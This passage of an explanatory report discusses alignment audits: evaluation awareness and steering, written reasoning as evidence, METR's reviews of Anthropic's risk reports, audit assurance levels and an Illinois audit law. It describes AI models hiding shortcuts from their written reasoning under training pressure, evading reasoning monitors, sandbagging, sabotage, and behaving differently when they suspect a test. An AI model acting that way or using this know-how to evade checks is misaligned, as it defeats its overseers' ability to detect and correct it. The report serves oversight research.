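Even these scores overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers had tried ten probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 versions of the oracle. Some of the success on BBH may also come from the format of the prompts. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.97.

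The result is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 43%, which also relies on readings from inside a model. Donnelly and colleagues tested a probe and a lens reading that followed Anthropic's published methods. The lens reading had a median score of 0.53, and the probe scored no higher than 0.56. They did not test Anthropic's full process on Claude, in which an investigator can combine several tools with the transcript. But an auditor can't put much weight on a percentage from such a process without knowing its error rate.

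The symbol is an imperfect standard for judging the tools. It tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen had described as test questions, but slightly less often on those where Qwen had suspected someone of testing its conduct. In scenarios designed to tempt an agent into harmful acts, the original model voiced suspicion that its conduct was being tested in 13.5% of responses, while the trained model added the symbol to only 0.2%. Alignment audits are mostly concerned with such scenarios. Some of the tools' apparent failures may therefore have occurred because the symbol did not track the model's awareness of being tested.

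### Turning the suspicion down

If auditors can't hide a test from a model, they can try to reduce its internal sense of being tested, for example with a steering vector. Hua and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model trained to write a certain kind of code annotation only during evaluations. When they steered it towards deployment, it wrote the annotations less often. Donnelly and colleagues tried both steering and plain statements in the system prompt. The table shows how often their model added the symbol.

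| Prompts | No statement about testing | Told it is in deployment | Told it is not being evaluated | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| BBH | 63.2% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Steering nearly eliminated the symbol where it had been fairly rare, but had little effect on exam questions, which are obvious tests. Telling the model that it was in deployment also had little effect, perhaps because a developer can evaluate a deployed model. Telling it explicitly that it was not being tested eliminated the symbol almost completely. But the researchers had trained this model to link the symbol to its evaluation status, so the result is less promising than it looks. A model like Mythos 5.2 might take an unprompted assurance that nobody is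 testing it as further evidence of a test.

Even if steering stops the model from writing §, the model may still suspect that it is being tested. An auditor is also interested in how steering affects the model's other behaviour. When Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered models' awareness of tests, the effects on safety differed between models in both size and direction.

Steering can still help answer cheema's question. An auditor could run the same scenarios without steering, with steering meant to reduce the model's sense of being tested, and with equally strong steering in unrelated directions. If only the first kind of steering made sabotage more common, the model's good behaviour had probably depended on recognising the test. If nothing changed, the result would be mildly reassuring, provided the auditor had some evidence that the steering had reduced the model's suspicion.

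### Written reasoning as evidence

Auditors rely on a model's written reasoning because it can reveal a motive that its actions don't show, as it did for the saboteur that refused a false emergency order. This evidence is useful only while the model has no incentive to keep its motives out of what it writes, and developers can create that incentive by accident.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the shortcuts it discussed would have greatly overestimated how well the training had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its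 reasoning.

Donnelly and colleagues deliberately caused a similar separation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the original Qwen described the prompt as a test question in 43% of its responses. After the training to suppress such remarks, the model made them in only 20% of its responses, but it added the symbol to 99.9% of its answers. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had roughly halved.

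Models may also need to write less down. AISI estimated that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The limit for models it had tested earlier was about six minutes. Newer models were better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't test how often models do this unprompted. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

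*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), based on interviews with 25 experts, had warned of such changes. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

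An auditor can give more weight to what a model's reasoning contains than to what it leaves out. A stated plan to deceive is a strong reason to investigate further, even though the model may be role-playing. The absence of such a plan means much less, particularly if training has penalised the model for writing one. A transcript can't show whether it was penalised, so the auditor also needs the developer's training records.

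## METR's outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders rarely see the training records and monitoring logs that an audit of a model's objectives may need. Anthropic summarises some of this material in its risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked one part of that argument for METR, the nonprofit that also tested Mythos 5.2. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

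### How a risk report makes its case

A risk report describes ways a company's models could cause catastrophic harm and argues from evidence how likely each is. Anthropic published a pilot version in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe it as practice for possible future obligations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models.

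The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and discusses misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic published it on August 14, and it covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The misalignment section is mainly about Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which the company does not plan to release.

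In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) assessed how much reassurance about each route to catastrophe came from the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and what the company could detect and stop. The evidence was strong against plans that needed long, reliable work without detection, but weaker against harm from a single act, since running one destructive command takes much less skill than deceiving a developer for months. The eight claims in the August report are more elaborate, but most still concern capabilities, tendencies or safeguards.

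In Claim 1, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. If that is true, even a hostile model would probably fail or get caught.

Claims 2 to 4 are about tendencies. Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and pervasive misalignment from the context-dependent kind, which appears only under certain conditions. It argues that the expected harm is low from known misalignment and from unknown context-dependent misalignment. The remaining possibility is a model with a severe, pervasive flaw that nobody has noticed. Claim 3 is that this is "very unlikely", and Anthropic gives four reasons:

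- Its experience with earlier models suggests that such a flaw is unlikely.
- Its experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced one.
- The alignment assessment makes one unlikely.

None of the four reasons is enough by itself to make a hidden flaw "very unlikely", so the claim depends on their combined weight. Suppose each reason would cut the odds of a hidden flaw by two-thirds. If the odds start even and the reasons are independent, all four together would reduce the probability to about 1.2%. But the reasons overlap, because Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models comes partly from audits like the one it used on the new models. A flaw that such audits can't detect would undermine both the first reason and the last. If those two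 count as one, the probability is about 3.6%.

Claims 5 and 6 are about safeguards. Some of Anthropic's monitors read records of what models have done, while other measures, such as sandboxes, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers, can stop an action before it takes effect. The company assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. It can still undo a bad code change that a monitor finds a day later, but it can't retrieve a copy of the model's weights that has left the company. Anthropic also separately treats diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks.

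Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment. One plausible reason is that Anthropic uses its own models to monitor other agents, and a pervasive flaw could affect the monitors too.

The last two claims address what the others might have left out. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough possible threats, and Claim 8 is that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is poor evidence on whether Claude models can be trusted.

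### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Jurkovic and colleagues' conclusion relies mostly on the capability premise. They doubted that the evidence could rule out misalignment, and that doubt is hard to reconcile with the "very unlikely" in Claim 3. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were not confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk, though they did not conclude that the models were misaligned or that the overall rating was wrong.

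A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how reviewers can accept the rating while doubting most of the case for it. It assumes that a catastrophe happens only if a model is misaligned, the model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and safeguards fail.

| View of the evidence | Model is misaligned | It is capable enough | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust all three premises | 2% | 2% | 40% | 0.016% |
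| Trust only the capability premise | 30% | 2% | 70% | 0.42% |
| Trust all three, with a more capable model | 2% | 50% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Trust only capability, with a more capable model | 30% | 50% | 70% | 10.5% |

The two views' risk estimates for a weak model differ by a factor of 26, but both are below half a percent. For a much more capable model, the estimate is still 0.4% under one view but more than 10% under the other. Agreement that the risk is low because capabilities are limited therefore lasts only until the next large improvement. The table probably understates the problem, because a more capable model would also be better at recognising an audit and evading a monitor.

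The capability premise is uncertain too. For its June 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what it could do. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it still misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. This judgment is useful evidence about research ability, but a model could be a mediocre researcher and still be good at hiding what it does.

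Other parts of the August report give further reasons to doubt the weaker premises. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several mistakes that Anthropic disclosed there. The company had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which can teach a model to leave things out, as Google found with Gemini. It had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once failed to monitor unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these mistakes, but they make it harder to treat reasoning that looks clean, or a monitoring log with no alerts, as strong evidence.

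### What METR saw and who controlled publication

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the evidence in the report supported its claims, but not whether Anthropic had chosen that evidence well.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these examples lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of what monitors miss would be useful to an attacker and might end up in a later model's training data. But someone who read only the public report would probably have overestimated the monitoring. METR's review corrects that impression, though readers still can't judge the examples for themselves. Anthropic later found that its new offline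 monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, which independently supports METR's doubts.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR says that it made only minor changes to wording and methodology after Anthropic's feedback and did not change its conclusions. The veto is still a weakness in the arrangement, because the public might never learn about a review that a company had blocked, though nothing suggests that this has happened.

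In its statement of scope, METR does not mention payment or how many hours the work took. The review appeared 67 days after the public report, but this is only a rough guide to how long METR had, since it may have received the internal version earlier. Anthropic did not pay for METR's later evaluation of Mythos 5.2, but that was separate work.

### More access, more redactions

Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), five days before the review came out, so the announcement isn't a reply to METR's criticism. The company says that it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with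 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

On November 5, METR published its first results under much deeper access, including its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the August report. METR had the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more specific than the October review's general doubts about the evidence, and Anthropic's data probably helped METR reach it.

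The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback of this access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

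In October, METR saw relatively little and published its review uncut, while in November it saw far more but could show readers only a minority of its best evidence. The November terms seem better overall, since an evaluator who has seen the evidence is more likely to be right and readers at least know that something is missing. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

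### Earlier outside reviews

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year by then. The table compares four of its reviews.

| Review | Anthropic's material | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material | Risk was low, but the tests might miss some misaligned reasoning |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The report and additional non-public material | Risk was very low, but the report did not establish this |
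| October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Risk was low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
| November 2026, automated research | The private report and extensive other data | Risk was low, but models might have crossed the warning threshold |

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's tests would not make obvious. It considered this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. A year later, limited capabilities were still the main source of reassurance, even though models were much stronger.

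The May 2026 review is the clearest example of a sound conclusion supported by a poor argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It also pointed out that the argument did not account for AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

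Anthropic responded to METR in these earlier cases. While METR was examining the company's February 2026 report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent it a revised version, and METR published reviews of both. METR also updated its review of the automated-research section to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even then, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

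In all four reviews in the table, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating of the risk. The simplest explanation is that the risk was low. But these reviews don't show what would happen if METR thought the risk was high and a valuable product was waiting for release. A company would then have much more reason to use a veto, dispute the findings or look for a friendlier reviewer.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

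In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of outside check, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models through an API, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models in simulated settings, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. It saw some sycophancy in every model from either company except o3.

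The testers could discover behaviour that the model's developer had never reported, which METR could not do from a document. But they could not see the other company's monitoring or internal use of its models, so they could not have assessed most of the claims in a risk report. Their independence was also unusual, because a competitor has little reason to be lenient but may have a reason to be harsh, or to be polite in the hope of the same treatment.

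### Reviewing an argument and auditing a model

If the developers of the CoinRun agent had written a risk report claiming that its goal was to reach the coin, citing a thousand successful levels as evidence, a good reviewer could have rejected that inference from the report alone. But to find out what the agent's goal was, someone would have had to move the coin and run the agent again.

A review can also cover things that testing a model can't. Conversations with Mythos 5 wouldn't reveal whether Anthropic's staff respond to alarms, or whether the company has overlooked an important threat. METR's doubts about monitoring could be correct even if Mythos 5 had no bad objectives, and they would remain even if the next model did perfectly in an alignment audit.

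Outside evaluators can review a developer's report and also draw on their own tests. For its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR used its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, and preliminary results from unreleased tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives its own assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than judging a case that one of those companies had written.

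Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this second kind of work is more urgent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, produce new evidence, and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then try to replicate a safety measure, scientists outside the industry could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent.

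Anthropic keeps access confidential because some of the evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to redact some material, so she and Anthropic disagree mostly about how much. Her argument is strongest for evidence about objectives, because experts still disagree about how to interpret it. Readers can reasonably trust METR's report that a sandbox had a hole, but if it reports that a model's reasoning showed no sign of a hidden goal, they need to know which transcripts it read, how it chose them, and whether training had penalised the model for writing such goals down.

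## The AI Assurance Levels proposal for outside audits

In four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but it had only a single document for one review and extensive company data for another. Someone who hears only the verdict can't tell how much METR checked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that every outside audit of a leading AI company state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence its conclusions deserve. The paper appeared in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-founded to promote such audits.

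An assurance level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how well the company performed. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. In audits of a model's objectives, the higher levels do more to establish whether the company is telling the truth than whether anyone's methods can find a hidden goal.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

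Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous work by an outside party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation matters because a developer that claimed almost nothing could easily get its claims verified.

Under the AI Assurance Levels proposal, auditors would examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one system can give a false picture of the rest. The term for this mistake is an abstraction error. The public chatbot may be safe while an internal research model with wider permissions is not. A model may pass its audit and get a new tool or a looser filter the following week. It may refuse harmful requests in a chat window but cause harm inside an agent that chains many actions together. Or the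 company may protect its public service well but secure its model weights poorly, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the service's safeguards.

An audit of released products would miss models used only inside the company, but a model that writes research code or monitors other agents could do serious damage before any customer sees it. To find such models, auditors need to know what computing hardware the company has and how it is used, since a large amount of unexplained computing could be a sign of an unannounced model. They also need to know who makes decisions and what incentives those people have. Interviews may reveal a habit of cutting corners that doesn't appear in any policy document.

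### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Access to models | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, plus written reasoning and output probabilities | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Partial access to internals | That the sampled records are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
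| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | As for AAL-3, with tamper-evident records | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit focuses on one system. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, does some red-teaming, reads selected documents and interviews key staff. The company supplies written statements about, for example, how it trained the model, and the auditor largely accepts them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first audits at this level. They acknowledge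 that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats some of the company's own evaluations to see whether the company ran them as described. It compares statistical signatures to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. It reads release checklists and records of decisions, then asks staff how decisions happen in practice. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but a company could still hide a problem in records that the auditor did not sample.

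An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system, process or decision. The lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialists, and reviews major training runs and releases as they happen. Automated checks compare the company's use of computing power with the work it has declared, which should reveal a large secret training run. Someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. AAL-3 still leaves doubts about sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself, and about weaknesses that nobody in the industry knows about.

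AAL-4 assumes that the company will take every opportunity to cheat. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, and chips produce signed records of their configuration. Auditors destroy some chips to look for tampering, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing. The paper calls this "treaty-grade" assurance, because one possible use is an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards. Neither government would trust claims made by the other's companies. A small deception could also matter a lot, since someone can disable a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

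Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, such as those that in the past year have produced a system within three months of it. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

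### The argument for deep access

Before the AI Assurance Levels were proposed, Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to examine more than a model's outputs. At the time, outside auditors of leading models could usually do little more than query them and read a summary document. The researchers argued that a finite number of queries cannot establish that a model never fails, because there are too many possible inputs and auditors try only the ones they think of. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed ability returns. They also introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, code and internal test results, which help an auditor decide what to test.

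One example in the proposal is a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Conversations show only how the model behaved in them. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander. But a capable model's activations will usually encode what a user has just said, so even one that doesn't pander would rarely pass this test.

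Later experiments give the argument mixed support. In AuditBench, the most successful tools worked through text alone. In Pando, the internal tools that helped used gradients, which Casper and colleagues had recommended for finding failures, but the gains were modest. The case for seeing training records looks stronger. An auditor would struggle to discover by questioning Gemini that Google had accidentally penalised its written reasoning, but could see this directly in a training log.

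Black-box tests remain necessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they should be the minimum in any audit, because they provide concrete evidence about the actual system and their results reflect how it would behave in practice. This argument is good for a program that ranks job applicants, but weaker for a model that may behave differently when its inputs look like a test.

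### Looking for a hidden objective at each level

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant secretly favours its developer's products when it gives advice. If the preference arose by accident, the company would probably like to find it. But someone at the company could also have trained it in deliberately.

At AAL-1, the auditor can pose as customers who would be better off with a rival's product, read the assistant's reasoning, and compare earlier and later versions to see when a preference appeared. That might reveal a fairly open bias. But the auditor can't confirm that customers get the audited version, and must rely on the company's account of how it trained the model.

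AAL-2 would let the auditor confirm the version, rerun some of the company's alignment tests, and search part of the training data for a cause. The auditor could easily miss the cause by reading only a sample. If 100 of a million training examples caused the preference, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 37% chance of seeing none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the company chose the sample, it could make sure the auditor saw none.

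At AAL-3, the auditor can search all the training data, test versions of the model that only employees use, and suppress a suspicious internal feature to see whether the preference disappears. AAL-4 adds confidence that the records are complete, and so that nobody taught the preference in an undeclared training run or served customers a different model. Only AAL-4 is designed to catch a company that planted the preference and is determined to hide it.

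If the preference arose by accident, the top levels help less, because an auditor with full access to an honest company would know roughly what the company knows. Anthropic has all its own weights and records, and METR still thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment.

A hypothetical example shows that improving audit methods can matter more than eliminating deception by the company. Suppose the methods find 60% of hidden objectives when the auditor has the right model and genuine records, but there is a 10% chance that the company has supplied the wrong model or false records, in which case the audit finds nothing. The audit then detects 54% of hidden objectives on average. Eliminating the deception would raise that to 60%. Improving the methods until they find 80% would raise it to 72%, even with the deception still in place.

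The model may mislead the auditor too. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that AI systems were at least a few months away from very sophisticated scheming against audits, and that auditors would eventually need to rule out deception "by human or machine". Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones did not. An auditor's identity could therefore affect the results at any assurance level.

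### Protecting secrets

Brundage and colleagues say their plan depends on four conditions: high standards for audits, more auditors, stronger incentives for companies to take part, and technology that makes AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible. Most objections to outside auditing are reasons to doubt that one of these conditions will hold.

Companies worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or model weights, and such a leak would also endanger the public if criminals obtained the material. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run almost any analysis through a controlled interface without copying the weights, or can work on the company's premises under legal duties of confidentiality. They point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors because rival developers regularly try to recruit them. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive information to potential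 buyers in secure rooms, and that an audit team can restrict the most sensitive material to a few members.

These are good answers for the lower levels, but at the higher levels, the information that would convince a sceptic is often what a company most wants to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs may help, because they let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing anything else, but they are still too slow to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related system that keeps both the model and the auditor's tests private, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

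The paper therefore calls on governments, philanthropists and companies to fund this research and start pilots early. Some of this work has begun. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) on ways to produce evidence about AI systems from training to deployment.

### Finding the auditors

When the paper appeared, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. The companies these people assess can also offer them lucrative jobs.

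Brundage's answer is to build "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). The paper also proposes accreditation for auditors, and legal protection for those who test in good faith, so that a company can't sue them over an unwelcome finding. It describes training academic researchers, including graduate students, as particularly promising because they already have many of the technical skills.

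Mixed teams should work for security and governance, where professions already exist. Objectives are harder to audit, because interpreting a strange transcript takes experience that accountants and penetration testers are unlikely to have. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, which would take up the time of the company's experts.

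### Cost and incentives

The estimated costs may be small for a leading developer, but a start-up that could not afford even AAL-1 might decide not to launch a product. Brundage and colleagues accept this trade-off and suggest reserving the expensive levels for the greatest risks. They expect automation to lower some costs, though auditors may spend the savings on more thorough checks as the stakes rise. If only careful companies pay for audits, they bear a cost that less careful rivals avoid.

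The paper therefore recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. It also recommends that regulators decide quickly whether insurers may exclude harm caused by AI from ordinary policies. A business that knew it was uninsured would have a reason to prefer an audited model. But some developers sell little to businesses or governments, so the paper discusses legal mandates without recommending a specific one.

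### False reassurance

Financial auditors have long faced what the paper calls an "expectations gap". The public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. The same could easily happen with AI, because "Audited at AAL-1" sounds like an achievement to anyone who doesn't know that the auditor accepted most of the company's statements without verifying them.

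Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the concern is sound.

Brundage and colleagues reply that each level comes with a list of what it cannot detect. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. Until the body exists, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reviews of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

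Such a body would need standards that auditors can't satisfy by ticking boxes. These are difficult to write for a model's objectives, because developers would soon train their models to pass any fixed set of test scenarios. The paper proposes keeping the goals of an audit general and letting auditors choose and change their methods, which leaves a lot to their judgement.

### Who pays the auditor

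An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient with the client. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and lead auditors who own no shares in the company they audit. They also consider having auditors paid by insurers, from a fund run by regulators, or through an industry levy, but recommend none of these because the evidence is limited.

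The proposal also includes placing auditors inside companies for long periods, as regulators do at large banks and American nuclear plants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in September 2026, and the company has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that this arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may find it hard to criticise them.

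AVERI does not plan to sell audits, though it is helping to run pilots. Kahn reports that by its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists the donors as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, the Good Forever Foundation, the AI Underwriting Company, Sympatico Ventures, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides a majority of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models.

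Some of these supporters have a stake in the outcome. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and writes standards that auditors could check. Others work for METR and Apollo Research, which could receive more work if audits became routine. The paper's estimates of cost and readiness come partly from people who would like audits to happen, though this doesn't make the arguments wrong.

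The AI Assurance Levels proposal called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. In September, safety claims still relied entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies had selected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which proposes a separate body for accreditation and funding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. As Desai points out, the White House accord behind the pledge does not define who may do the work or what independence requires, so each company can apparently still choose its own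 auditor.

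## What Illinois law requires auditors to check

A company that signed the voluntary White House accord can still decide not to hire an auditor, but Illinois will soon require the largest developers to hire one. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first US state law to require independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The auditor must check whether a company follows the Act's main safety rules and its own published framework. Nobody has to investigate the models' goals, so an audit is more likely to expose an objective that the company knew about and concealed than one it had missed.

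### Who needs an audit, and when

The Act covers developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers need an auditor. These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York use the same revenue threshold. A start-up with a very capable model but revenue below the threshold would not need an audit, although it would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents.

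Annual audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first crosses the threshold, whichever is later. Most of the Act takes effect a year earlier. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay gives the AI safety community roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will require.

The duties to have a safety framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so an auditor who began work in early 2028 would have little conduct to examine. Companies will have older records because California already requires similar frameworks, but those records concern a different law. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

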